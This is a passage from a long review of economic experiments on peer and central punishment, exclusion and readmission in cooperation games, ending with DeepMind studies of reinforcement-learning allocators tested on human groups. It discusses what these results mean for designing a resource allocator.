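*Punishment Strategies across Societies* (2021), a study from the University of Haifa, casts doubt on the idea that people fine contributors out of revenge. Among the eight cities with the most antisocial punishment, only Samara and Seoul showed a significant link between being fined in one round and fining contributors in the next. The Haifa researchers then ran their own experiment with 192 students. If revenge were the motive, players should fine contributors less when they never meet the same player twice,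 but such fines were about equally common in fixed and changing groups. Players who had just been fined were also no more likely to fine contributors. This is good evidence against revenge for past fines, but it does not rule out that players fined contributors because they expected a fine from them in the same round, as some of Fehr and Gächter's players may have done.

The Haifa study instead found many "norm-keepers", who fined people for giving either less or more than they themselves did. In the 16-city data, norm-keepers made up 10 percent of participants in Boston and 55 percent in Athens. People who fined only contributors were rare in most cities. Most antisocial punishment may therefore come from people who dislike any departure from what they consider normal. Some norm-keepers may have other motives, though, since someone who fines at random would also be classified as one.

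In *Conditional punishment* by Li, Molleman and van Dolder (2020), people also adapted their fines to what others did. The 999 participants played a single prisoner's dilemma and decided how heavily to fine a partner who defected, depending on how an earlier group had behaved. Some fined more when more of the earlier group had cooperated, assigning 1.6 points if almost nobody had and 6.3 if almost everybody had. Others copied the earlier group's fines. Participants could fine only defectors, so the experiment shows how people enforce a common standard but does not directly test how they fine contributors.

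Another explanation for antisocial punishment is spite and competition for status. A punisher usually spends 1 token to destroy 3 of someone else's, and so gains 2 tokens relative to that person. Sylwester and colleagues argue that this relative gain drives antisocial punishment, and experiments that vary the price of a fine partly support them. In a Swiss experiment they review, antisocial punishment disappeared when a fine cost the punisher as much as the target. In a Dutch one, it fell from 28 percent of all fines at the usual price to 13 percent when a fine cost the punisher three times as much as the target. But those who still punished antisocially at the higher price lost more than their targets with every fine, so they must have had some other reason.

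Even punishing contributors may sometimes help. *The social benefits of “anti-social” punishment* reports that such punishment can sustain cooperation when conditional cooperators punish people who cooperate whatever others do. Those unconditional cooperators can make defection safe, much as an allocator would if it always restored a defector's full share.

### "Perverse" punishment and the group average

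The definition of antisocial punishment compares the target's contribution with the punisher's. Some economists compare it with the group average instead, and call a fine *perverse* if the target gave at least that much. Suppose four players contribute 2, 6, 14 and 18 tokens, for an average of 10. If the player who gave 2 fines the one who gave 6, the fine is antisocial but not perverse, and the reverse is true if the player who gave 18 fines the one who gave 14.

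Fu and Putterman's *Appendix to When is Punishment Harmful to Cooperation?* applies both definitions to the 16-city data. The choice of definition hardly affects the comparison between cities, because those with a high share of antisocial fines also had a high share of perverse ones. It matters more for how people respond, because players did not know who had fined them but did know whether they had given less than the average.

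The table shows how a player's next contribution changed for each token that others spent on fining that player. Fu and Putterman adjusted for the player's rank in the group because, even without fines, high contributors tend to give less later and low contributors tend to give more.

| Cities | Player below the average | Player at or above the average |
|---|---|---|
| Eight with least antisocial punishment | +0.93 | −0.12 (not significant) |
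| Eight with most antisocial punishment | +0.33 | −0.24 |
| All 16 | +0.52 | −0.20 |

On these figures, one well-aimed token offsets about 2.6 misdirected ones across all cities, but only about 1.4 in the cities with the most antisocial punishment. False positives may therefore reduce cooperation directly, as well as making compliance less rewarding, because people fined after doing their part tend to contribute less in the next round.

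### Whether punishment pays

Fines cost both sides tokens, so a group can contribute more and still earn less. In the first round of Fehr and Gächter's experiment, groups that could fine earned about 40 percent less than groups that could not. Fixed groups were ahead by the fourth round and reshuffled groups by the ninth. By the tenth round, the gains were roughly 20 percent in fixed groups and 10 percent in reshuffled ones. *On Perverse and Second-Order Punishment in Public Goods Experiments with Decentralized Sanctioning* (Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman, 2004) concluded that peers' fines usually bring little or no net gain, because they are costly and sometimes punish the wrong people.

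Dreber, Rand and colleagues (2008), in *Winners don’t punish*, added punishment to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, the 104 participants could cooperate, defect or punish, and there was always a 75 percent chance of another round. Cooperating cost 1 unit and gave the other player 2 or 3, depending on the session. Defecting took 1 unit from the other player, and punishing cost 1 unit and made the other player lose 4. The option to punish raised cooperation from 21 to 52 percent of decisions when cooperating gave 2 units, and from 43 to 60 percent when it gave 3. Average earnings did not change significantly in either case.

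The players who punished most tended to earn least. In the version with the smaller benefit, none of the five top earners ever punished. Successful players still responded to defection, but typically by defecting in return, as in tit-for-tat, while low earners more often paid to punish. In a two-player game, withdrawing cooperation affects only the defector. In a public goods group, contributing less also hurts those who contributed, so members can't single out a defector this way. An allocator can, by withholding one recipient's share. The successful players' strategy is therefore closer to temporarily cutting a defector's share than to leaving it unchanged.

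Later in 2008, Gächter, Renner and Sefton reported that groups with fines earned more than groups without them if the game lasted long enough. They compared games of 10 and 50 rounds in groups of three. In the long games, cooperation became established and players hardly needed to fine anyone. Reason quotes their conclusion that the costs of punishment become "negligible" in the long run. According to National Geographic's *Why punishment is worth it in the end*, some players took chances or punished others without consequences as the game's final deadline approached, though Gächter considered such a deadline unrepresentative of real interactions.

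The two results are compatible. The pairs in Dreber and colleagues' experiment met for at most nine rounds, and Dreber and colleagues acknowledge that punishment might raise earnings in longer games. In a long game, the threat of punishment can increase cooperation more than punishment itself does. The Haifa study found signs of this even over ten rounds. Among participants who never fined anyone or fined only free riders, contributions rose more in the first round with fines, before anyone had been fined, than in all the later rounds combined.

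However, the long-run gain depends on accurate information. Ambrus and Greiner (2011) ran long public goods games with penalties of different severity. When players saw contributions correctly, harsher penalties raised both contributions and net earnings. When the information was sometimes wrong, a standard penalty left groups worse off than no penalty, even in the long run. A very severe penalty brought earnings back only to about the level without punishment, because the gains from extra cooperation only offset the losses from punishment. For an allocator with unreliable records, these results with faulty information are more relevant than those from long games in which players had accurate information.

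In the largest test to date, reported in 2025, Alsobay and colleagues had about 7,100 people play 360 versions of the public goods game. Punishment consistently raised contributions, but its effect on earnings ranged from a gain of more than 40 percent to a loss of more than 40 percent, depending on the version. Whether players could communicate was the best single predictor of this effect. Evidence that punishment raised contributions in one game therefore doesn't reliably predict whether it will leave the recipients of another resource better off.

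### Retaliation and rewards

In most of these public goods experiments, players could not retaliate against the person who had fined them. In 2008, Nikiforakis added a stage in which they could. Players retaliated against about a quarter of fines, and contributors became less willing to fine free riders. Cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than they did when nobody could fine anyone. In the games run by Dreber and colleagues, some pairs also punished each other until their interaction ended, and each player lost far more than the original defection had cost.

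Cooperation can survive retaliation against punishers. In *Punishment Can Support Cooperation Even When Punishable*, Fu, Ji and colleagues let players fine others for punishing or for failing to punish. Cooperation improved as much as it did with a single round of fines, and they saw no sign that players penalized those who had declined to punish. However, Engelmann and Nikiforakis point to evolutionary models in which fines are less likely to raise a group's earnings when players have a wide choice of punishment strategies, even in long games.

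Rewards avoid much of this conflict. In 2009, Rand, Dreber and others let players in a repeated public goods game pay to raise or lower one another's earnings. Rewards maintained contributions as well as fines did, and groups earned more with rewards. When both options were available, fines reduced earnings without raising contributions.

An allocator cannot simply copy this result. The players' rewards gave the receiver more than the giver paid, but an allocator that divides a fixed pool can give one recipient a bonus only by giving the others less. To them, the bonus may look much like a fine. Rewards are more promising when the allocator can offer something that takes little from the pool, such as earlier access to idle computing time.

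### What changes when an allocator punishes

When an allocator does all the punishing, recipients can't take direct revenge on each other. They also can't cut the shares of people who contributed more than they did, provided the allocator relies on its own measurements.

Many allocators would need information from recipients, though. Farmers may report neighbours who take too much water, and users of a computing cluster may rate one another's conduct. If complaints or low ratings reduce a recipient's share, recipients can again punish each other, this time through the allocator. In the peer experiments, about 62 percent of what participants in Athens spent on fines went to antisocial punishment. If complaints followed the same pattern, an allocator that acted on them would mostly penalise people who had contributed at least as much as their accusers.

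This is an inference, since none of these experiments tested an allocator that acted on complaints. Complaints could be more reliable than fines if recipients know that someone will check them, or if they feel that a false accusation is worse than an unkind fine. They could also be less reliable, because the sender gives up almost nothing by complaining, and antisocial punishment in the Dutch experiment was most common when fines were cheap to impose. If the allocator shares out what it withholds, the sender profits from a successful complaint, whereas a punisher in the public goods game always loses tokens.

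An allocator could reduce the danger by using complaints only to decide whose contributions to check. It should then compare the accused recipient's contribution with the published rule, regardless of what the accuser gave. If the rule requires recipients to return 72 percent, one who returned 10 percent may correctly report one who returned 40 percent. That complaint would be antisocial by the 16-city definition, but the accused would still have defected. If the accused had returned 80 percent, the complaint would be wrong even if the accuser had returned everything.

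## Experiments with central punishers, errors and readmission

When an allocator checks complaints against its own records, it controls punishment instead of the recipients. No classic experiment tests exactly this arrangement. The closest ones study people who fund or choose a punishing authority, punish others based on false records, or return after being excluded.

### Paying for a punisher and choosing to live under one

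Somebody has to pay for a system of punishment, and members may prefer to leave that to others. In 1986 the social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi reported an experiment in which groups of four in Japan could contribute to a joint good and to a fund that fined the member who had contributed least. People who trusted others least contributed little without a fund but were the readiest to pay into one. Yamagishi later repeated the experiment with 48 North American groups and got the same main results. The Americans cooperated more without a fund than the Japanese had, but paid about the same amount into it. Kamei, Putterman and Tyran, in *Civic Engagement as a Second-Order Public Good*, also found that people will keep building a sanction scheme if it costs little compared with the benefits of the public good.

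Cost rarely stops software from punishing defectors, but recipients may not want to live under its penalties. *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (Gürerk, 2007) describes an experiment on this reluctance that Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach published in 2006. Before each of 30 rounds, 84 participants chose between two groups. Both groups played a public goods game with 20 tokens per person, but only one allowed members to fine or reward each other.

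| | Group with sanctions | Group without |
|---|---|---|
| Share of participants, first round | 37 percent | 63 percent |
| Average contribution, first round | 12.7 | 7.3 |
| Average earnings, first round | 38.1 | 44.4 |
| Share of participants, last round | 93 percent | 7 percent |
| Average contribution, last round | 19.4 | 0 |

From the fifth round on, high contributors in the group with sanctions earned more than free riders in the other group. The early joiners were already more cooperative, but that can't explain the whole result. Four in five people who later moved into the group with sanctions raised their contributions at once, and more than a quarter went from giving nothing to giving all 20 tokens. In a follow-up with fines only, Gürerk told new participants how earlier groups had fared. The new participants were less reluctant to join and lost less to fines, which suggests that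 an operator should publish the results of earlier rounds.

Members of these groups still punished each other. *Social Norms, Endogenous Sorting and the Culture of Cooperation* describes an experiment that also offered central punishment. Participants rejected plain peer punishment and chose either an elected judge or peer punishment with a chance to agree first on what members ought to do, which were equally efficient. Nicklisch, Grechenig and Thöni (2016), in *Information-sensitive Leviathans*, found that the popularity of central punishment depends on the combination of how well members can observe contributions and whether cooperative members escape punishment.

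Talking also made a large difference in a common-pool experiment that Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner published in 1992. Groups of eight decided how heavily to use a resource that paid less as total use grew. With neither talk nor fines, they earned about 21 percent of the maximum the resource could yield. When members could fine each other but not talk, they used the resource better but kept only about 9 percent after the cost of the fines. Groups that talked once and then chose their own system of fines netted about 90 percent. More cooperative groups may have been likelier to adopt fines, so the system probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

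### One punisher, or a vote

In another of Gürerk's experiments, a team leader chose whether to reward teammates individually or fine them. Almost all leaders began with rewards, and at first their teams did better. Most leaders later switched to fines. By the end, cooperation had collapsed under rewards, while leaders and teammates under fines still contributed a lot. Because the leaders chose their own scheme, some of this difference may come from differences between the leaders rather than from the fines.

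In *Monopolizing sanctioning power under noise eliminates perverse punishment but does not increase cooperation*, Fischer and colleagues (2016) tested whether putting one punisher in charge raises cooperation when information about contributions is imperfect. Over 30 rounds, having a single punisher ended perverse fines but did not make people cooperate more.

*Democratic Punishment in Public Good Games with Perfect and Imperfect Observability* (Ambrus and Greiner, 2015) found that groups cooperated more and earned more when they decided whom to punish by majority vote than when members punished individually. This was true whether their information was accurate or inaccurate, mainly because voting curbed antisocial punishment. Avoiding misdirected fines may not be enough for a lone punisher, who may still fine defectors too rarely. An allocator that only stops punishing the wrong people could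 have the same problem.

### What false records cost

*Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment* (Ambrus and Greiner, 2011) measured how unreliable records affect the value of punishment in the long games mentioned earlier. Its 339 participants played 50 rounds in groups of three. In each round, a player either kept 20 tokens or contributed them all, which paid 10 tokens to every member of the group. In the noisy versions, a contributor's public record showed no contribution 10 percent of the time, and the players knew this error rate. The records of players who kept their tokens were always correct. A standard fine took 3 tokens from the target for each token the punisher spent, and a severe fine took 6.

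Ambrus and Greiner report average earnings and contributions, so the gain from extra contributions and the cost of the fines can be calculated separately. The table shows the change in tokens per player per round, compared with the same game without fines.

| Records and fines | Gain from extra contributions | Cost of the fines | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, standard | +3.40 | −2.54 | +0.86 |
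| Accurate, severe | +6.01 | −3.36 | +2.65 |
| Noisy, standard | +2.78 | −5.70 | −2.92 |
| Noisy, severe | +6.00 | −4.54 | +1.46 |

With standard fines, noise only slightly reduced the extra cooperation but more than doubled the cost. The loss of 2.92 tokens is significant in a regression that uses all the versions, but not in a direct comparison of the noisy groups with and without standard fines. The gain of 1.46 tokens with severe fines is not significantly different from zero.

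Punishers did not become more cautious when a record might be wrong. With standard fines, they spent an average of 2.2 tokens on someone recorded as a free rider in the noisy game and 1.3 in the accurate one, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni had also found, in *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt* (2010), that people were willing to punish on doubtful information and that punishment could then reduce welfare.

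As cooperation improves, a larger share of the players recorded as free riders are innocent. With standard fines and noise, players contributed 48 percent of the time, so about 8 percent of recorded free riders had in fact contributed. With severe fines, players contributed 80 percent of the time, and 29 percent of recorded free riders had contributed. If everyone contributed, every recorded free rider would be innocent. An allocator that deters defection well therefore needs stronger evidence before each penalty than one that deters it badly, even if their measurements are equally accurate.

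Contributors who were fined tended to give less afterwards, as in the 16-city data. The effect was weaker when their public record had been wrong, perhaps because they could see why the others had fined them. This is a reason to show recipients the record behind a penalty.

An allocator can give withheld shares to other recipients instead of destroying them, so the group's average earnings could rise even when the records contain errors. But an operator who looked only at that average would not notice what wrongly accused recipients had lost.

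Severe fines raised contributions in a game where records never falsely showed a free rider as a contributor. Severity may help less when defectors often escape. Sousa (2010) found that a sanctioning system could not promote cooperation when enforcement was unlikely and free riders often went unpunished. Baumann and Friehe's *Proof beyond a reasonable doubt* found that, in a game where players could take from others, potential takers responded strongly to the expected probability of punishment but not to the size of the punishment. These results suggest that harsher penalties are a poorer substitute for detection than Becker's theory implies.

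### Waiting for a second defection

Sometimes the record is accurate but the action went wrong, as when a payment fails. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber studied this in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), in which 384 people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a 7 in 8 chance of another round. A player who cooperated lost 2 points and gave the other player 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the session. In most sessions, the computer reversed one move in eight at random. Players knew the error rate but could not tell whether the other player's defection was intended.

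Fudenberg and his co-authors distinguish leniency, which means not retaliating against a first defection, from forgiveness, which means returning to cooperation after retaliating. When cooperating gave the other player at least 4 points, people were lenient in 63 to 67 percent of cases. In a version without errors, they were lenient in only 42 percent, even though cooperating gave the other player 8 points. The table shows the estimated points per game that six strategies would earn against the mix of strategies people actually used.

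| Strategy | Gives 3 | Gives 4 | Gives 5 | Gives 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | −1.25 | 6.92 | 13.27 | 28.13 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.40 | 8.71 | 14.64 | 29.01 |
| Defect only after two defections in a row | 1.53 | 8.69 | 14.65 | 29.67 |
| Grim trigger | 3.02 | 8.40 | 12.33 | 23.99 |
| Grim trigger after three bad rounds in a row | 1.79 | 9.02 | 14.67 | 29.23 |
| Always defect | 3.73 | 8.53 | 11.33 | 21.04 |

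When cooperation was worth little, always defecting earned the most. In the other three columns, leniency mattered more than forgiveness. The grim trigger that waits for three bad rounds never forgives, yet it did about as well as the strategy that retaliates after two defections and then relents. But games averaged only about eight rounds, so permanent defection rarely lasted long. Always cooperating did worse than either lenient strategy in every column.

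FORRT's atlas of replications lists one repeat of the *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* experiment, a successful one by Camerer and colleagues in 2016.

An allocator could copy this leniency by excluding a recipient only after two failures in a row. But if it published the rule, recipients could return nothing in every other round without penalty. Fudenberg and colleagues show that a player who alternates like this can exploit the same rule in the prisoner's dilemma. Their participants rarely used such strategies, but they did not know the other side's rule. Counting failures over a longer period, such as two in any five rounds, would make the rule harder to exploit while still excusing a single mistake.

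### Exclusion and return

*Exclusion and Reintegration in a Social Dilemma* (Solda and Villeval, 2020) compared exclusions of different lengths. In Lyon, 208 people played 20 rounds in groups of four. Each round, a group account received 20 units for every active member. Members could take up to 20 units each, and each unit left in the account paid every active member 0.4 units. They then saw what everyone had taken and could vote to exclude others. Two votes were enough to exclude a member. An excluded member received 10 units a round, watched the others play, and later rejoined the same group on the same terms as before.

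Exclusion always lasted one round in one version and three rounds in another. In a third version, the voters chose between one and three rounds. The average amount taken covers rounds with at least three active members.

| Length of exclusion | Average taken | Average earnings, everyone | Average earnings while not excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exclusion possible | 16.9 | 21.9 | 21.9 |
| One round | 10.1 | 21.6 | 24.8 |
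| Three rounds | 5.0 | 22.6 | 26.2 |
| Chosen by vote | 7.3 | 22.5 | 26.2 |

A three-round exclusion prevented overuse much better than a one-round exclusion. Groups used the longer exclusion less often, so it did not keep people out for more of the game. The earnings figures imply that members spent about 22 to 23 percent of the game excluded in all three versions. Earnings across all members did not differ significantly from those in the game without exclusion, since active members gained about as much as excluded members lost. Exclusion could also harm those who remained. With only two active members, a unit left in the account paid out 0.8 units in total, so cooperation was no longer worthwhile.

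The effect of a longer exclusion on behaviour after readmission depended on who had set its length. When the length was fixed, people returning after three rounds took about 4 units less than those returning after one, after Solda and Villeval adjusted for differences in earlier behaviour. When the group had voted on the length, people returning after two or three rounds took about 3 units more than those returning after one.

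Some returning members voted to exclude everyone else. When the length of exclusion was fixed, 43 percent did so after one round and 27 percent after three, but this difference disappeared after adjustment. When the group had chosen the length, 8 percent did so after one round, 50 percent after two and 46 percent after three. Solda and Villeval suggest that people see a short exclusion as forgiving only when the group could have chosen a longer one. Fehr and Rockenbach similarly found in 2003 that people returned more money to investors who could have threatened them with a fine but chose not to. But in the exclusion experiment, groups gave the worst free riders the longest exclusions, and those people may have behaved worse after any penalty.

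An allocator with a fixed rule resembles the versions of the experiment with fixed-length exclusions, where a longer exclusion improved behaviour without measurably increasing revenge. If the allocator shortens the penalty for a first offence, it could also state the full penalty so that recipients can see it was lenient. This suggestion is inferred from votes among people, who may not see a software setting as mercy.

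Evidence from courts and prisons gives some support to leniency for first offences. Solda and Villeval cite a 2017 study by Mueller-Smith and Schnepel, in which sparing felony defendants a formal conviction reduced reoffending among first-time defendants but had no effect on repeat offenders. Studies of sentence length have found different results. Green and Winik (2010) used the random assignment of judges and found that longer prison or probation terms had no effect on reoffending. Drago and colleagues (2009) studied an Italian pardon and found that the threat of a longer sentence deterred former prisoners more, but the effect was weaker for those who had already spent a long time in prison. Prison also affects people's job prospects and the company they keep, so these results apply only loosely to withholding a share of a resource.

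Researchers have studied the length of exclusion more than the terms of return. Neuhofer and Kittel (2015) found that permanent exclusion had a stronger effect than exclusion for one round. But neither their experiment nor Solda and Villeval's tested readmission on a reduced share or after partial repayment, both of which an allocator could offer.

### When a penalty becomes a price

Fines can also increase the behaviour they are supposed to discourage. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) recorded how often parents collected their children late from ten day-care centres in Haifa. After four weeks, six of the centres began charging parents 10 shekels for arriving more than ten minutes late. Late collections roughly doubled at these centres but not at the other four. The centres dropped the fine after 12 weeks, but late collections stayed high.

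Parents may have felt obliged to be on time until the fine made lateness seem like a service they could buy. Another explanation Gneezy and Rustichini considered is that parents did not know how the centre would respond to lateness, and the small fine showed them that nothing worse would happen. Either could explain why lateness stayed high after the fine ended.

Ten centres is a small sample. The experiment also tested only one low fine, so it can't show how parents would have responded to a higher one. Other evidence on small charges is mixed. Holmås and colleagues reported in 2010 that patients in Norway stayed in hospital longer when the municipalities responsible for their further care faced fines for delay. In Ireland, however, a 15-cent levy cut plastic bag use by more than 90 percent.

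The risk for an allocator is greatest when the penalty is smaller than the gain from defecting. In the opening example, two rounds of exclusion still leave a defector 8 units ahead. A recipient who always returned a fair share out of obligation might see a published two-round penalty as permission to take that profit. A third round would remove the profit, but the persistent lateness in Haifa suggests that a lost sense of obligation may not return when the penalty changes.

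### Stakes, time and the means to contribute

Participants in these laboratory experiments had little to lose. They earned about 18 euros on average in Lyon, 22 US dollars at Harvard and 29 Australian dollars in Sydney. Someone who risks losing a month's benefits has a stronger reason to comply, but also a stronger reason to hide a defection. Punishing them by mistake would also do far more harm.

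The longest of these games lasted 50 rounds, all within a single session, so even permanent exclusion could cost a player only part of a day's earnings. No player had a record of defection that followed them for years. These experiments therefore can't show when an allocator should delete such a record.

The experimenters also explained the penalties and error rates to participants in advance and, in Lyon and Sydney, tested whether they had understood them. Many recipients of real resources will know less. If they don't know which behaviour leads to a penalty, a longer penalty won't deter them, and they may mistake a recording error for unfair treatment.

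Every player in these experiments was able to contribute, even after an exclusion. In Lyon, readmitted members could cooperate by leaving units in the account. Every defection was a choice, except where the computer had reversed a player's move. The experiments therefore provide no evidence that excluding a farmer whose crop has failed would lead to a larger return later.

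## AI allocators tested on groups of people

In the experiments described so far, people did the punishing, and defectors never lost the means to contribute. Researchers at the AI company Google DeepMind have since run three studies in which software allocated resources among players who earned real money. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) used the 200-unit pool from the opening example, where a recipient who gets nothing can return nothing.

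### Three simple rules and the poverty trap

The three simple rules are the equal, mixed and proportional rules described earlier, which give the equal split a weight w of 1, 0.5 and 0, respectively. Every game starts with equal shares. Koster and colleagues call each share an endowment and use "surplus" for the part a player keeps.

The proportional rule shuts out anyone who returns nothing, and it also makes smaller differences compound. Each round, the ratio between two players' shares is multiplied by the ratio of the fractions they return. Suppose three players return 72 percent of what they get and the fourth returns 60 percent. The fourth player's share shrinks by a sixth each round relative to the others' shares. After ten rounds, the fourth player gets about 9 units while the others get 54 each. After 23 rounds, the fourth player's share is below one unit, and that player can no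 longer return anything.

Even a player who returns more than the 71 percent needed to sustain the pool can fall into this poverty trap. If one player returns 72 percent and the other three return 80 percent, the pool stays full, but after 20 rounds the first player gets about 8 units instead of 50. To recover, that player must return a larger fraction than the others do, and so keep even less of a small share. The proportional rule compares recipients with each other rather than with a fixed standard, so it can treat a compliant recipient like a defector when the others return more.

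### Training a planner on virtual players

Reinforcement learning takes far more games than people could play, so Koster and colleagues trained their allocator, which they call a social planner, with simulated players that imitated people. They first recorded 537 four-player games. Hand-written or random rules divided the pool in 303 of them, and an early prototype of the planner did so in the other 234.

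They then trained neural networks to act as virtual players by predicting what each player would return. A virtual player takes in nine numbers: the four current endowments, the four previous returns and the size of the pool. It also has a memory of earlier rounds. It outputs a probability for each of several ranges, such as returning between 70 and 80 percent. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the recorded games.

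The planner is another neural network. It takes in the last round's endowments and returns and the size of the pool, then divides the pool into five parts, one for each player and one to leave unspent. Training over many simulated games shifted it towards divisions that increased the total surplus of four virtual players over 40 rounds. The objective had no terms for equality, punishment or readmission. Koster and colleagues then stopped training the planner and tested it on new people.

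Tacchetti and colleagues point out that this method is circular. Designers need a good model of people to find a good rule, but they need records of people playing under that rule to build the model. The virtual players imitate people who played under other rules, so they can fail badly in unfamiliar conditions. They worked well in this game, where the surplus, inequality and length of the human games all fell within the range predicted by simulations with virtual players.

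### Results with new players

The first experiment had 640 participants in 160 groups, with 40 groups for each allocator. They played 40 rounds without knowing how many there would be. The Gini coefficient measures inequality in the players' total surplus.

| Allocator | Games that lasted to round 40 with at least one player | With all four players | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rule | 5 percent | 5 percent | About 0.1 |
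| Mixed rule | 30 percent | 30 percent | About 0.1 |
| Proportional rule | 60 percent | None | Just under 0.4 |
| Trained planner | 65 percent | About 36 percent | Just over 0.2 |

Groups under the planner had about 150 percent more surplus than groups under the proportional rule, which did best of the three simple rules. Inequality was low under the equal and mixed rules mostly because pools collapsed and left everyone with little, so it is not a reason to prefer those rules.

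The planner was less successful at keeping people in the game. It kept all four players active in about 14 of its 40 games, compared with 12 for the mixed rule, and the average number of active players did not differ significantly between the two. Its clear advantage over the mixed rule was in surplus, while it outperformed the proportional rule on surplus, equality and inclusion.

In the planner's games that lasted to the end, groups with more surplus tended to share it more equally (the correlation between surplus and inequality was −0.5). Under the proportional rule the correlation was +0.69, because in the most productive games one or two players had often taken over the pool. In longer simulations with virtual players, games lasted 271 rounds on average under the planner, 105 under the proportional rule and 32 under the equal rule. The length of the planner's games varied widely, though,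 with a standard deviation of 251 rounds.

### What the planner did with defectors

The planner typically gave a defector nothing for one to five rounds and then made a generous offer. That range includes the three rounds needed for deterrence in the earlier calculation, although that calculation was not part of the training objective.

The planner also treated defectors more harshly when the pool was low. The supplement to an earlier version of the study, *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024), describes a simulation that tested this directly by giving the planner a false figure for the pool's size. The planner divided the pool about as unequally as the proportional rule when the figure was a tenth of the true size, and more equally when the figure was too high.

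The ceiling on the pool gives a planner that maximizes only surplus a good reason to behave this way. While the pool is well below 200, moving 10 units from a player who returns nothing to one who returns 80 percent adds 11.2 units to the next round's pool. When the pool is full, the extra returns may be wasted. If three players share all 200 units and return 80 percent, their 160 units grow to 224, and the 24 units above the ceiling are lost. The planner could instead give about 21 units to a fourth player who returns nothing, and the pool would still refill. The group's surplus for that round would rise from 40 to 57 units.

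When the pool is full, forgiving a defector can leave the group no worse off, even if the defector hasn't reformed. This requires a resource with a limit beyond which savings are useless, such as a full reservoir or a computing cluster with idle hours. Money in a budget that carries over to the next year has no such limit, so its allocator would need another reason to forgive.

Koster and colleagues report that the planner excluded not only defectors but also players who had returned a sizeable amount in the previous round. Some of these players may have returned little in earlier rounds, but the exclusion would look like a mistake to a player who had just contributed. The planner may not have needed detailed histories to do well, since a version without memory performed only slightly worse.

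### A simple rule that depends on the pool

Nobody can easily explain a neural network's allocations to the people who receive them. Koster and colleagues therefore looked for a formula that did roughly the same thing. They kept the mix of an equal and a proportional split but let the weight w rise with R, the number of units in the pool:

w = (R/200)ᵏ

The researchers tried many values of k on virtual players and chose 22, which produced the most surplus. With k = 22, the rule is the one mentioned earlier that evens out the shares only when the pool is almost full. The table shows the shares it gives when one player returned nothing in the last round and the other three returned equal amounts.

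| Pool (R) | w | Share of the player who returned nothing | Share of each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 190 | 0.32 | 15.4 | 58.2 |
| 180 | 0.10 | 4.4 | 58.5 |
| 160 | 0.007 | 0.3 | 53.2 |
| 100 | 0.0000002 | Practically 0 | 33.3 |

The excluded player can contribute again once their share reaches one unit, which happens when the pool holds about 169. How long that takes depends on the other players, so a defector can't work out the length of the penalty from a published formula alone. In the opening example, the pool holds about 151 after the fourth player defects. If the others keep returning 36 units each, the pool stays there and the exclusion never ends, but if they return 80 percent of their shares, the pool passes 169 within two rounds.

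A player can still profit from defecting under the formula. Suppose three players always return 80 percent and the fourth always returns nothing. The pool then fluctuates below the ceiling, and the fourth player's share fluctuates with it, mostly between 4 and 39 units. In the long run the free rider keeps about 20 units a round, while each contributor keeps about 11. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that learned allocation rules may not withstand strategic participants, and a formula copied from a learned rule can have the same weakness.

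### Explaining the rule, retraining the planner and playing again

The second experiment compared the proportional rule, the pool-dependent rule and the original planner, with 40 groups for each. This time the instructions explained how the two rules worked. The planner and the pool-dependent rule both produced more surplus than the proportional rule, and did not differ significantly from each other. The pool-dependent rule had the lowest inequality. Players under the proportional rule now knew that their shares would follow their returns, so ignorance of the rule cannot explain its poor results.

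For the third experiment, Koster and colleagues trained new virtual players on 990 games, including some under the successful allocators, and used these players to train a new planner. They tested this planner and the pool-dependent rule on 80 groups each. The new planner produced significantly more surplus, but the rule again divided it more equally. In simulations, also rewarding the planner for equality lowered the surplus, so there seems to be a trade-off between surplus and equality once an allocator performs this well.

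Players nevertheless preferred the simple rule. They rated it as fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging contributions, and were more eager to play under it again. But the comparison was uneven, because players under the rule were told how it would respond to a full or an empty pool, while those under the planner were told only that it aimed to earn everyone as much as possible. Each player also rated only one allocator. Players may have been responding more to the explanation than to the allocations, and they may also have disliked the planner's exclusion of recent contributors. It may matter little to an operator whether the explanation or the allocations mattered more to players, because a short formula is much easier to explain than a network.

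In the fourth experiment, 80 groups played three games in a row, half under the new planner and half under the proportional rule. Each game lasted at least 25 rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after every further round. Players under the proportional rule also read that the group could sustain the pool if everyone kept 29 percent. The planner's groups had more surplus in every game. Their surplus grew from the first game to the third, while surplus under the proportional rule fell.

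This is good evidence that the planner's success doesn't depend on players being inexperienced. But the experiment did not include the pool-dependent rule, so it is unknown whether that rule would work as well once players had discovered how to profit from it by free riding.

### Moving defectors instead of excluding them

An allocator can also recommend who interacts with whom. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) connected 16 players in a network for 15 rounds. Each round, players chose either to cooperate with all their neighbours or to defect. Cooperators paid 0.05 per neighbour to give each one 0.10, while defectors paid and gave nothing. The allocator then recommended links to add or cut, which the players concerned could accept or refuse.

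As in the pool experiments, McKee and colleagues trained the planner in simulation. Their artificial players were simpler, consisting of a few equations whose values they fitted to human games. The researchers compared the planner with a network that never changed, random recommendations, and a rule that separated defectors from cooperators and linked cooperators to each other.

| Recommendations | Participants | Cooperation in the last round |
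|---|---|---|
| None | 176 | 42.8 percent |
| Random | 208 | 57.0 percent |
| Separate defectors from cooperators | 176 | 61.2 percent |
| Trained planner | 208 | 77.7 percent |

Groups began with 69.5 percent cooperation on average, and only the planner's groups finished higher. The planner almost always recommended linking two cooperators and cutting links between two defectors. Early in the game it proposed many links between defectors and cooperators, but later it more often proposed cutting them. Defectors ended up with a few neighbours, nearly all of them cooperators, while cooperators had many neighbours of both kinds.

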